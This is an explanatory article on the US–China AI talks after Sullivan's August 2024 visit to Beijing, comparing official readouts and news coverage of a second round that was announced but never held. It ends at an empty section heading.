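# Jake Sullivan's August 2024 visit to Beijing and the second round of US–China AI talks that was not held

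## What US–China talks on AI had taken place before August 2024?

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to US President Joe Biden, visited Beijing on 27–29 August 2024 for talks with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and meetings with other Chinese leaders, including President Xi Jinping. Delegations from the two governments had met formally once to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), in Geneva that May. After Sullivan's visit, the Chinese government said that both sides had agreed to a second round, but it did not take place before the Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025.

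### The strategic channel

The visit was the latest in a series of long private meetings between Sullivan and Wang, which American officials call the strategic channel and Chinese officials call "strategic communication". Biden and Xi agreed to set it up when they met in Bali, Indonesia, in November 2022. The plan nearly fell through a few months later, when a Chinese balloon crossed North America and the US Air Force shot it down. Wang agreed to try again in Vienna in May 2023, although the Americans had arrived unsure whether he would, according to *The inside story of the secret backchannel between the US and China* (Sevastopulo, 2024), which drew on interviews with officials from both countries.

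Three more meetings followed, in Malta in September 2023, Washington in October and Bangkok in January 2024. A senior American official gave reporters this count in the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA official's briefing on U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's visit* (2024) counts only three rounds in all before August. It leaves out Washington, presumably because Wang had gone there to see Biden and settle the details of a summit. The difference is minor, but it is typical of the two governments' records of the same events.

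Sullivan and Wang's meetings were deliberately long, usually ten to twelve hours over two days. The US side aimed for about one a quarter but did not manage it. Seven months passed between the Bangkok and Beijing meetings, which the American official attributed to the two men's schedules. In Vienna, the hosts of one dinner limited it to four officials a side so that Sullivan and Wang would have a real discussion. An American who was involved told Sevastopulo that it is rare to see both governments set aside their talking points. Washington used the meetings mainly to explain its intentions. The official on the August press call played down "deliverables" and said the purpose was to clear up misperceptions before competition turned into conflict.

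According to a Chinese official whom Sevastopulo interviewed, Wang used the meetings in Vienna, Malta and Bangkok to press the same three points each time: Taiwan was a red line, China did not accept the American description of the relationship as a competition, and China opposed US export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Privacy helped most on Taiwan, because Beijing understands that Washington has far more influence over Taipei than Beijing does, but does not say so in public. Officials on both sides also preferred the pairing of Sullivan and Wang. The Biden administration's first meeting with senior Chinese officials, in Alaska in 2021, had turned into a public quarrel with Wang's predecessor, Yang Jiechi.

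Nearly all of this comes from officials who had reason to praise the channel. Rorry Daniels, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, was less positive. She told Sevastopulo that it had been very successful at short-term stabilisation and at warning the other side of moves it might find damaging, but that she saw no sign yet that it was building support in either country for a less confrontational relationship.

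Sullivan and Wang discussed creating an AI dialogue when they met in Malta to work out what a meeting between Biden and Xi might achieve. They also discussed two other possible outcomes. One was reopening the military communication lines that China had cut in 2022. The other was a deal on fentanyl, in which the US would lift sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute and China would crack down on exports of the chemicals used to make the drug. Other officials would have to carry out the AI talks.

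### From the Woodside summit to Geneva

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. US officials call this the Woodside summit, while Chinese officials call it the San Francisco meeting. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, but the US and Chinese readouts described the purpose of the talks rather differently.

A readout is a government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. The other side need not have approved it, and outsiders can seldom check it because governments rarely release transcripts. Officials choose what to include with several audiences in mind. *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* (Brookings, 2023) lists some of the audiences for China's readouts of an earlier visit by Secretary of State Antony Blinken: Chinese citizens who want to know that their leaders stood firm,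 Chinese bureaucrats who need to hear that they may deal with Americans again, and Washington.

The two governments can describe the same conversation very differently. China-US Focus' *Tale of Two Readouts* (2024) compares their summaries of a Biden–Xi phone call in April 2024. The US summary put AI risks and counternarcotics near the top, while the Chinese summary mentioned them briefly and gave a good deal of space to Xi's own priorities, including Taiwan and US limits on Chinese technology. The commentator concluded that neither side had lied. A subject's absence from one readout is therefore weak evidence that nobody raised it, and an agreement that only one government reports is that government's version of events until the other confirms it.

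The US and Chinese readouts of the 2023 Woodside meeting describe the AI talks differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and make it safer through government talks. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) does not mention AI risk or AI safety. It lists the talks under "dialogue and cooperation", quotes Xi naming AI alongside climate change as an area of common interest, and records his complaint that US export controls were meant to contain China. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the AI agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance remained unclear.

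Both governments announced each step in the six months before the first session, and their announcements matched. After Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January, an American official in the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Foreign Minister Wang* (2024) expected the dialogue "sometime in the spring". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) also gives spring. In Beijing on 26 April, Blinken promised the talks "in the coming weeks", as the Washington Examiner reported in *US and China to launch AI dialogue 'in the coming weeks'* (2024). The Chinese side included the first meeting in a five-point consensus, which Xinhua published the same day as *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024). The delegations met on 14 May.

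According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), US officials told reporters on the Friday before the Geneva talks that the session would have no particular deliverables and would involve no technical collaboration or joint work on frontier research. They said US technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation" and that they did not expect a joint statement.

Those limits excluded much of what observers thought Beijing wanted. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, cited a note from the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, whose analysts expected China to prefer discussing joint AI development, while the Americans cared most about managing high-risk frontier models. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China would take part anyway because it could gain insight and influence in international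 discussions and look like a responsible power. A US official said that other countries would give more weight to US ideas about safe AI if they saw Washington engaging seriously with China.

One fairly concrete subject the delegations could have discussed was human control of nuclear weapons. The State Department had been urging China and Russia to match US declarations that only humans would make decisions on using them. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that a US official declined to prejudge the discussion when reporters asked whether the issue would have priority in Geneva. Zhao thought that Chinese policy specialists supported keeping humans in control but that the leadership found the topic politically unattractive. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the session.

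### The Geneva talks

The talks took place on 14 May 2024. Two officials led the US delegation: Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, who was acting as the State Department's special envoy for new technologies. The Department of Commerce, which administers export controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, director-general of the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese delegation. His delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi directs. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

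The newsletter Geopolitechs took the choice of Yang as a sign that Beijing saw the dialogue first as part of US–China relations and only second as a discussion of AI safety. Yang came from the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, while its arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance. The Americans, who sent technology specialists, seemed to want a professional exchange. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because the Chinese side also included several technical agencies, and American officials also described the talks as part of "responsibly managing competition", a phrase more about the relationship than about AI.

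Both governments published accounts the next day. The White House described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese foreign ministry used much the same language. Both governments reported that the delegations had explained how they approach AI risk. The accounts otherwise have little in common. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) shows that each government reported its own complaint but not the other side's.

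The US complained about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), but the White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Before the meeting, a US official had told reporters that China was deploying AI across its civilian, military and national security sectors in ways that undermined the security of the US and its allies. Geopolitechs guessed that the complaint concerned surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

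China objected to US restrictions on its AI sector, as Xi had already done in broader terms at Woodside. Yang's department published its account on WeChat, and Geopolitechs reproduced it in Chinese with an English translation. In that translation, China takes a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its own website, translates the same words as a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The original is standard diplomatic phrasing, so little should be read into the English adjectives.

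The accounts also differ on where countries should set rules for AI. Chinese officials argued for the United Nations as the main channel. The White House did not mention the UN and wrote only of building "global consensus" on safe, secure and trustworthy systems. According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), Beijing wanted a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and the US government from dominating the rules, and partly to appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. US officials had put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

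The same article reports that the Chinese delegates tried to get the tightening limits on technology transfer reversed and proposed that the two countries consider joint AI research projects. Neither readout mentions this, and the article names no source for it. The account does fit what the Institute for China-America Studies had predicted. If it is right, the Chinese side asked in Geneva for the two things that US officials had publicly refused four days earlier.

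The Geneva session produced no agreement or joint statement. US officials had said beforehand that they were not seeking results of that kind, so the lack of them does not by itself make the meeting a failure by its organisers' standard. In *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Manoj Harjani noted that the delegates were mid-level officials and argued that the meeting's value lay in the precedent it set for later ones. He listed further export controls and a new Trump administration, which might suspend the talks altogether, among the things that could derail later meetings.

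Neither government announced a date for another session. The White House affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open on AI risk, and the Chinese ministry recommitted to what the presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Geopolitechs concluded from these statements that a second dialogue was likely. The Chinese name for the event, the "first meeting" of a dialogue, also suggests that officials expected more. But both governments had been much more specific in January, when they named a season for the talks.

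Over the summer, the signals about further talks were friendly but vague. On 6 June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy, said that the United States was interested in continuing the talks. China-US Focus gave the example of exchanging information on how each country aligns its most advanced AI systems with human values. On a press call on 23 August, an American official named AI as one of three areas from Woodside where Washington wanted its high-level meetings to produce concrete outcomes. On the other two, the official said that the militaries had restored every agreed line of communication except the one between theater commanders, and that China had recently put controls on three fentanyl precursors. On AI, the official said only that it was a "rapidly evolving topic" which the two leaders would presumably want to keep discussing. Two days later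 the Chinese foreign ministry published its own briefing on the visit, which covered Taiwan, tariffs and export controls at length and referred to more than twenty dialogue mechanisms between the two countries, but did not mention AI by name.

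## What did each government say about a second round in August 2024?

The Chinese foreign ministry left AI out of its preview of the visit. Three days later, on the evening of 28 August, it announced a second round, writing that Sullivan and Wang had agreed to hold further government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House readout, published the same day, did not mention a second round. Sullivan came closest to confirming the Chinese account on 29 August, when he told reporters in Beijing that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks".

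### The visit

Sullivan was the first US national security adviser to visit China since Susan Rice in 2016. He spent 27 and 28 August with Wang at Yanqi Lake, a secluded resort on Beijing's northern outskirts (Stars and Stripes, 2024). On 29 August he met General Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. That afternoon he met Xi at the Great Hall of the People.

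Sullivan said the meetings totalled 14 hours. Yang Tao, the diplomat who had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva, told reporters that evening that the six sessions with Wang had lasted more than 11 hours in total, according to Xinhua's *Foreign Ministry says important step taken with Sullivan visit* (2024). The two figures are consistent if the meetings with Xi and Zhang took up most of the other three hours. Neither man said how much of that time was spent on AI. The main subjects were Taiwan, the South China Sea, Chinese support for Russia's defence industry, trade and technology restrictions, and fentanyl. The two sides also began planning a call between Biden and Xi.

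### The Chinese wording

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the second round in the last sentence of a long readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). According to the English text, the two sides agreed on "institutional arrangements such as" a video call between theater commanders and the second round of AI talks, "at an appropriate time".

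"Institutional arrangements" probably means only that Beijing regarded the AI talks as a continuing series, like the other dialogues that the two governments had set up or resumed since 2022. The phrase does not show whether officials had prepared for the next session. In the ministry's own version, the call and the talks are themselves examples of institutional arrangements. Yang used the phrase in the same way the next day, when he listed the two events "among other institutionalized arrangements". Xinhua's *Wang Yi, Jake Sullivan discuss new round of interaction* (2024), which came out about three hours before the ministry's English text, refers instead to arrangements "for holding" the call and the talks. That wording could suggest that officials had already settled how the second round would work. Two independent translators left the phrase out with little loss of meaning. Zichen (2024),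 in *Readouts of Wang Yi*, has the two sides agreeing simply to hold both events.

The timing is just as vague. The ministry's "at an appropriate time" became "in due course" in English reports of Yang's briefing, and Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) states that the two sides would "arrange timely" both events. All three are probably translations of *shishi*, a stock adverb in Chinese official prose that means roughly "when the time is right". It sets no deadline and lets either government decide that the time is not right.

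Just before the sentence on AI, the ministry said the two sides had "discussed" a new round of interactions between Biden and Xi "in the near future". That timing is more definite than the timing it gave for the AI talks, but it described a firmer commitment to the AI talks, saying that Sullivan and Wang had "agreed" on them.

Beijing treated the second round as a result worth publicising. In his briefing, Yang listed it among the "new outcomes" that would help the two countries move towards what China calls the San Francisco vision. He did not give a date, though as head of the Geneva delegation he was well placed to know whether the two governments had one in mind. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the most senior meeting of the visit, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), contains nothing on AI, but it is mostly a statement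 of principles by Xi and covers hardly any specific business.

### The American wording

In its readout of the talks with Wang, the White House wrote that the two sides had discussed "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including counternarcotics, military communication, and AI safety and risk. It added that they planned a theater commander call and had discussed next steps to reduce the flow of synthetic drugs. On climate change, it announced that Biden's adviser John Podesta would soon travel to China. It gave no further detail on AI.

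The White House published one paragraph on the meeting with Xi, preserved by the American Presidency Project as *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*. According to this readout, the two sides discussed "further implementation" of the same three commitments, again with no mention of another session. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Vice Chairman* (2024), on the talks with General Zhang, does not mention AI. That omission is less significant, since neither government had listed defence officials in its Geneva delegation.

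Sullivan's press conference on the evening of 29 August is the only one of the four American texts that mentions another round. He raised it in his opening remarks, at the end of a list of what the meetings had covered. In the White House transcript, he describes the military item as "an upcoming engagement between our theater commanders" and the AI item as "work towards" more talks. By his account, the commanders' call was going to happen, while officials were still working on the AI talks. No reporter asked him about the AI talks afterwards, so he didn't have to say whether he accepted the Chinese word "agreed".

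The two governments' wording on the three future contacts compares as follows.

| | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 28 August | White House, 28 August | Sullivan's press conference, 29 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between Biden and Xi | Discussed, "in the near future" | Planning for a call "in the coming weeks" | Planning for a call "in the coming weeks" |
| Theater commander call | Agreed, "at an appropriate time" | Planned, "in the near future" | "There will be a call" |
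| Second round of AI talks | Agreed, "at an appropriate time" | Not mentioned | "Work towards another round" |

The theater commander call is the most useful comparison, because China announced it in the same sentence as the AI talks and used the same phrase about timing. China described a video call and the White House a telephone call, and Reuters' *Wang, Sullivan discuss China-US ties in lengthy talks* (2024) reported the different timings the two governments gave. But both governments announced the call on the same day, and Sullivan said the head of US Indo-Pacific Command and the commander of China's Southern Theater would take part. The two men spoke in September, so "at an appropriate time" was evidently not a polite Chinese way of saying no. The United States made no statement about the AI talks to match China's.

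The call would also complete the military communication lines agreed at Woodside. Sullivan called it "a very positive outcome" of the visit when a reporter from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, asked what US diplomacy towards China would focus on until January and what specific results the administration hoped to secure. He first named the overall stability of the relationship, then further progress on counternarcotics and deeper military communication, which he wanted to be able to "pass on to President Biden's successor". The other issues he listed were Taiwan, the South China Sea and Chinese support for Russia's defence industry.

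When a reporter asked directly what the administration hoped to finish in its last five months, Sullivan did not mention AI, the third of the Woodside commitments. An American official had grouped it with the other two on the press call six days earlier. The omission is only weak evidence that another round of AI talks was a low priority, because the answer was unscripted and Sullivan had brought up the talks himself a few minutes before.

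### What the two sides had agreed

China announced an agreement to hold a second round at some point, and Sullivan described work towards one. Both statements would be true if either Wang or Sullivan had proposed another session, the other had agreed in principle, and they had left the rest to their staffs. None of the American texts contradicts the Chinese version. It is fair to conclude that both governments intended to meet again.

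There is no public sign that they had agreed on anything beyond that. Neither government named a date, season, city, agenda or attendees for the second round. They also described the subject of the talks differently, much as they had after Woodside. Sullivan and the White House always referred to AI "safety and risk", while the Chinese ministry referred only to "governmental talks on AI". The officials may have gone into more detail in private, but the August statements were much weaker than those of January, when both governments had named a season for the first session.

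### How news reports described the agreement

Many readers outside government would have learned of the second round from news reports, several of which made it sound more definite than the official texts did, mostly through small changes. The Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2024) says the two sides agreed to hold a second round. It correctly attributes this to the Chinese foreign ministry but omits "at an appropriate time", so the round sounds already scheduled.

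Lim (2024), *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*, published in the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times, opened by stating that the two countries had agreed to hold a second round of talks on AI "cooperation". The article attributed this to Beijing only further down, where it added that the talks would take place at an appropriate time. "Cooperation" was the newspaper's word, which neither government had used for the AI talks in its readout. Before the Geneva session, US officials had ruled out technical collaboration.

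In the state-run China Daily, Zhang's *US, China vow more collaboration* (2024) reported that the two sides had agreed on video conversations between theater commanders "at an appropriate time" and on convening the second round of the AI dialogue. In this word order, "at an appropriate time" limits only the military call, so the AI talks appear to be settled. In Yang's briefing, the phrase applied to both. CGTN's *Xi-Biden interaction, red lines and agreements* (2024), published the same day as Zhang's article, reported that the two sides agreed "to hold in due course" the commanders' call and the second round.

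NBC San Diego ran a CNBC report that plans for a second round were "underway". This went further than either government's readout but was close to what Sullivan said the next day. Specialist newsletters simplified the news in their headlines. Geopolitechs wrote in its headline that China and the US had "agreed to hold" the second dialogue, but its first line cited only China's press release. Trivium China's *Wang and Sullivan agree to more AI talks* (2024) likewise named both men in its title but cited Chinese media coverage for the agreement.

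Other outlets did not report a second round. Reuters wrote that Washington wanted an understanding with China on AI safety standards, but it did not mention further talks. Stars and Stripes covered the planned calls between the presidents and between the commanders but not the AI dialogue. Their editors may have been short of space, or may have thought an undated promise in the last line of a Chinese readout was not news. Depending on the outlet, someone following the visit on 28 August could have read that the two countries had agreed to more AI talks, or read nothing about them.

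The academics Lim interviewed assumed the talks would happen but expected little from them. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore called the AI and military talks "some forward movement" in reducing uncertainty and miscalculation, but said such steps were incremental and "can be walked back". He added that a US president was unlikely to deliver much in his last few months in office, and that Beijing probably knew this.

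The simpler version was still in use on 27 September, when Peng (2024), the director of a Chinese research centre, began *China, U.S. Should Get Together on AI*, an argument for closer cooperation, with the August agreement. Peng kept the words "at an appropriate time" but wrote, without attributing the claim, that "both sides agreed". He did not indicate that only one government had announced the agreement.

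## What happened to the planned round after the visit?

The United States and China did not hold the second round in the nearly five months between Sullivan's visit and the end of the Biden administration. They did carry out other plans from August. Their theater commanders spoke within two weeks, and Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, in November, where they affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was the most concrete result the two governments produced on AI under Biden, but it came from the presidents' meeting rather than another session of the Geneva talks.

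### September and October 2024

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, and General Wu Yanan, the commander of China's Southern Theater Command, held their video call on 10 September, Beijing time, twelve days after Sullivan left. China had announced the call in August together with the second round of AI talks, which was not held.

The planned call between Biden and Xi seems not to have happened either. Sullivan had expected it "in the coming weeks", but the White House gave 2 April as the date of the presidents' last telephone call in its readout of their Lima meeting. They met in person instead, and an American official later said that the two sides had been working towards that meeting since Sullivan's trip.

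Also on 10 September, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding document on military AI at a summit in Seoul. Among other things, it called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended the summit but declined to endorse the document. This does not necessarily mean that China rejected the nuclear principle, since the document covered military AI in general and China may have objected to another part of it or to the forum.

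The two governments had several chances to arrange the AI talks that autumn. Blinken and Wang met in New York in late September. Defence officials held a working group meeting on crisis communications in late October and talks on safety at sea in early November. By then, six months had passed since the only formal session on AI.

### The White House preview of 13 November

Three days before the Lima meeting, a senior official on a White House press call reviewed the results of the Woodside commitments. On military communication, the official listed recent sessions and the first advance notices the two countries had given each other of long-range missile launches. On counternarcotics, the official cited Chinese controls on more than 55 drugs and precursor chemicals, and two sets of arrests in the previous month.

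The official said less about AI. The two sides had "begun to have difficult but productive conversations" about safety and risk, the official said, and these had paved the way for each country to co-sponsor the other's AI resolution at the UN General Assembly. Both resolutions predate Sullivan's August visit. The American one dates from March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks, so the conversations that contributed to it must have been earlier and less formal. The official mentioned no AI meeting after August and no plan for one.

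A reporter then asked what Biden most wanted to bring home from his last meeting with Xi. The official said there was no long list of outcomes. Washington wanted to keep the Woodside channels working, "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular", because it saw those two as critical to stability in the period ahead. The official did not single out AI, despite having named it as the third Woodside issue a moment earlier. Sullivan had also left AI out of a similar answer in Beijing eleven weeks before. The two answers are fairly good evidence that the White House did not regard another AI session as urgent.

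### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met at Xi's hotel in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Their governments issued separate readouts, which appear together in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. Each readout has one short paragraph on AI.

| Subject | White House readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI talks so far | "Candid and constructive" | "Candid and constructive" |
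| General aims | Address AI risks, improve safety and international cooperation, promote AI for good | Enhance international cooperation, promote AI for good |
| Nuclear weapons | Leaders "affirmed" the need for human control over the decision to use them | Leaders "stressed" the same need |
| Military AI | Leaders stressed weighing the risks and developing it prudently and responsibly | Not mentioned |
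| Second round of AI talks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two texts match almost word for word on nuclear weapons, and both refer to the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". These paired readouts rarely agree so closely, so officials almost certainly settled the wording in advance. Elsewhere, as usual, the American text emphasizes risk and the Chinese text cooperation. The White House also attributed to both presidents a sentence on military AI that the Chinese side did not publish. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul document on military AI.

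The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow either country to use AI to detect a missile launch, sort intelligence or suggest targets. Neither readout defines "human control" or provides a way to verify it. Some later descriptions are broader than the text. The Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons, a term that normally includes the warning and communication systems as well as the final order.

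Sullivan told reporters after the meeting that the two countries had never made such a statement before, according to the White House transcript. When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He was worried about a longer-term risk, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. He presented the statement as a basic principle that officials could build on to reduce nuclear risk and work on AI safety.

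Another reporter mentioned the Seoul document and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese government. Pressed on whether the negotiations had changed China's position, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He did not promise further steps, which he said would depend partly on China, and he did not mention another session of the talks in his answers on AI.

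### How long the statement took to negotiate

After leaving office, Sullivan gave two different figures for the length of the negotiations. In a January 2026 essay, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he put it at "more than a year". A month later, in the PBS interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he said "nearly a year". Lima came a year and a day after Woodside, so the longer figure would mean that the Americans had raised the matter before the Woodside summit, and the shorter one that they began soon after it. Both are round figures from memory, and on either count the negotiations were under way during the Geneva talks, during Sullivan's August visit and on the day China declined to endorse the document in Seoul.

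In his essay, Sullivan says a single sentence took so long to agree partly because Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral agreement with Washington would visibly distance Beijing from Moscow. This is an American negotiator's view of Chinese motives, and Sullivan has an interest in making the result look hard-won. Still, his account fits events in 2024, when Beijing declined to endorse a multilateral text in September and accepted the nuclear principle bilaterally in November.

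Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account of the Geneva talks, although by Sullivan's dating, their officials were already negotiating over them. He does not name the negotiators or say which channel they used. They may have used the strategic channel, since he and Wang had prepared the original proposal for AI talks there, but he has not confirmed this.

### Why Lima did not count as a second round

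The Geneva talks had dealt only with AI. In Lima, AI was one item on an agenda that included Taiwan, fentanyl, trade and North Korean troops in Russia, and the presidents affirmed a sentence their staffs had already written. In the PBS interview, Sullivan distinguished between the two, calling Geneva "a first session" and describing the nuclear agreement as something Biden and Xi reached in their last meeting.

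The contents differed too. Sullivan concedes in his essay that Geneva "didn't produce any significant results", but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. A second round would have been the obvious place to do that work, and Lima's one sentence on nuclear weapons could not replace it. Lima did, however, give the two governments a common public position, which Geneva had not. Contact on AI had evidently continued after May 2024, even though the formal sessions had stopped.

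Both readouts describe the AI dialogue approvingly, but neither says it will continue. The 2023 Woodside readouts had announced the first talks, so a summit readout would have been a natural place to announce the next ones. Instead, each government listed the channels the presidents valued or wanted to keep. The American list covers "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels". The Chinese list covers strategic communication, contact between the diplomatic and security teams, and dialogues on military, economic and financial matters. AI talks could perhaps fit under "diplomatic", since a foreign ministry official had led the Chinese delegation to Geneva. But China's foreign ministry, which had announced the second round less than three months earlier, did not mention that round when it described the presidents' review of AI cooperation.

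### The handover to the Trump team

The Biden administration had nine weeks left after Lima. A reporter there asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement or anything else the presidents had discussed. "No, obviously not," Sullivan said. He added that incoming administrations do not give assurances, and that his job was to set up the next one as well as he could. He said Biden had stressed to Xi the importance of keeping military communication going through the transition and beyond, but he did not report a similar request about the AI talks.

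In the Los Angeles Times report of May 2026, Sullivan recalled telling the incoming team during the transition "that they should really pick up that dialogue". He said their view was "far more laissez-faire" and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". This account relies on his memory, eighteen months later, of how another administration received a policy he had helped to create. His writing in the meantime suggests that little followed. In January 2026 he was still arguing that the two governments needed to "get started" on sustained, senior-level diplomacy over AI risks. Experts from both countries had continued to meet in Track 2 dialogues, which are talks between people who do not speak for their governments, but he did not consider these a substitute.

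### Official talks resume in 2026

The Trump administration changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose powerful cyberattack capabilities alarmed officials in both capitals. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing that May to hold new AI safety talks. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the next exchange for November.

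Diplomats and technology officials led the stand-alone Geneva talks. The new channel has far more senior leaders. It began within the trade negotiations, with a New York exchange that China's commerce ministry counted as a "first dialogue", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a separate session of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due that month.

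## Why was no second session held?

Neither government appears to have explained publicly why the second round did not take place, and neither announced a cancellation or blamed the other for a delay. The available explanations come from former American officials, anonymous people who attended the Geneva talks or knew about them, and analysts in both countries. Most of them spoke in 2026, when new talks were in prospect, and most were explaining why Geneva had gone badly. They said much less about why nobody set a date for a second round.

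The closest thing to a Chinese explanation is Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the university's AI governance centre. They write that the "scheduled second round" never reached the agenda after Trump took office. But neither government had announced a date for it, and their account does not cover the five months after Sullivan's visit when Biden was still president.

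China did not announce that it was suspending the AI talks, which is a small clue to why no second session was held. Beijing often breaks off official talks in protest and usually announces it. It suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024, six weeks before Sullivan's visit, it suspended arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI talks therefore probably lapsed without a formal Chinese withdrawal.

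### What went wrong in Geneva

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times article, cites four people who attended the Geneva talks. They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The article does not give the four people's nationalities, but its account follows the American delegation's hopes and disappointment. *MAD problem* (2026), published two days earlier, goes further, citing people familiar with the talks who said that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

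That stronger version is hard to reconcile with reports from 2024. The day after the session, both governments wrote that the delegations had explained how they approach AI risk. Eight days later, The Japan Times (2024) described seven hours of talks between about nine officials from each side, who stressed that both sides wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer-triggered nuclear war. The Chinese delegates may have been willing to discuss risk in general terms but not in detail while the controls stayed in place.

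Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment blames the choice of delegates. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The White House statement supports only part of this, since it lists several Chinese technical agencies among the participants. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) contradicts Singer more directly, describing technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva. The published lists name only the agencies and delegation leaders, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

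These accounts do agree that the two sides came to discuss different things. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre and did not take part in the session, called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written before the session, warned that without common objectives the channel could become another forum for a "ritual airing of grievances".

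All of this is good evidence about the first session, but it bears less directly on the second. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quotes a US official who said before the talks that the results would influence future rounds, so a poor result could well have made Washington less eager. But Wang and Sullivan discussed a second round 106 days after Geneva, when both governments knew how the first had gone, and disappointment did not stop them from agreeing in principle. It may have slowed the preparations, because anyone who wanted a better second meeting would first have had to negotiate a common agenda.

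### Chinese urgency and suspicion

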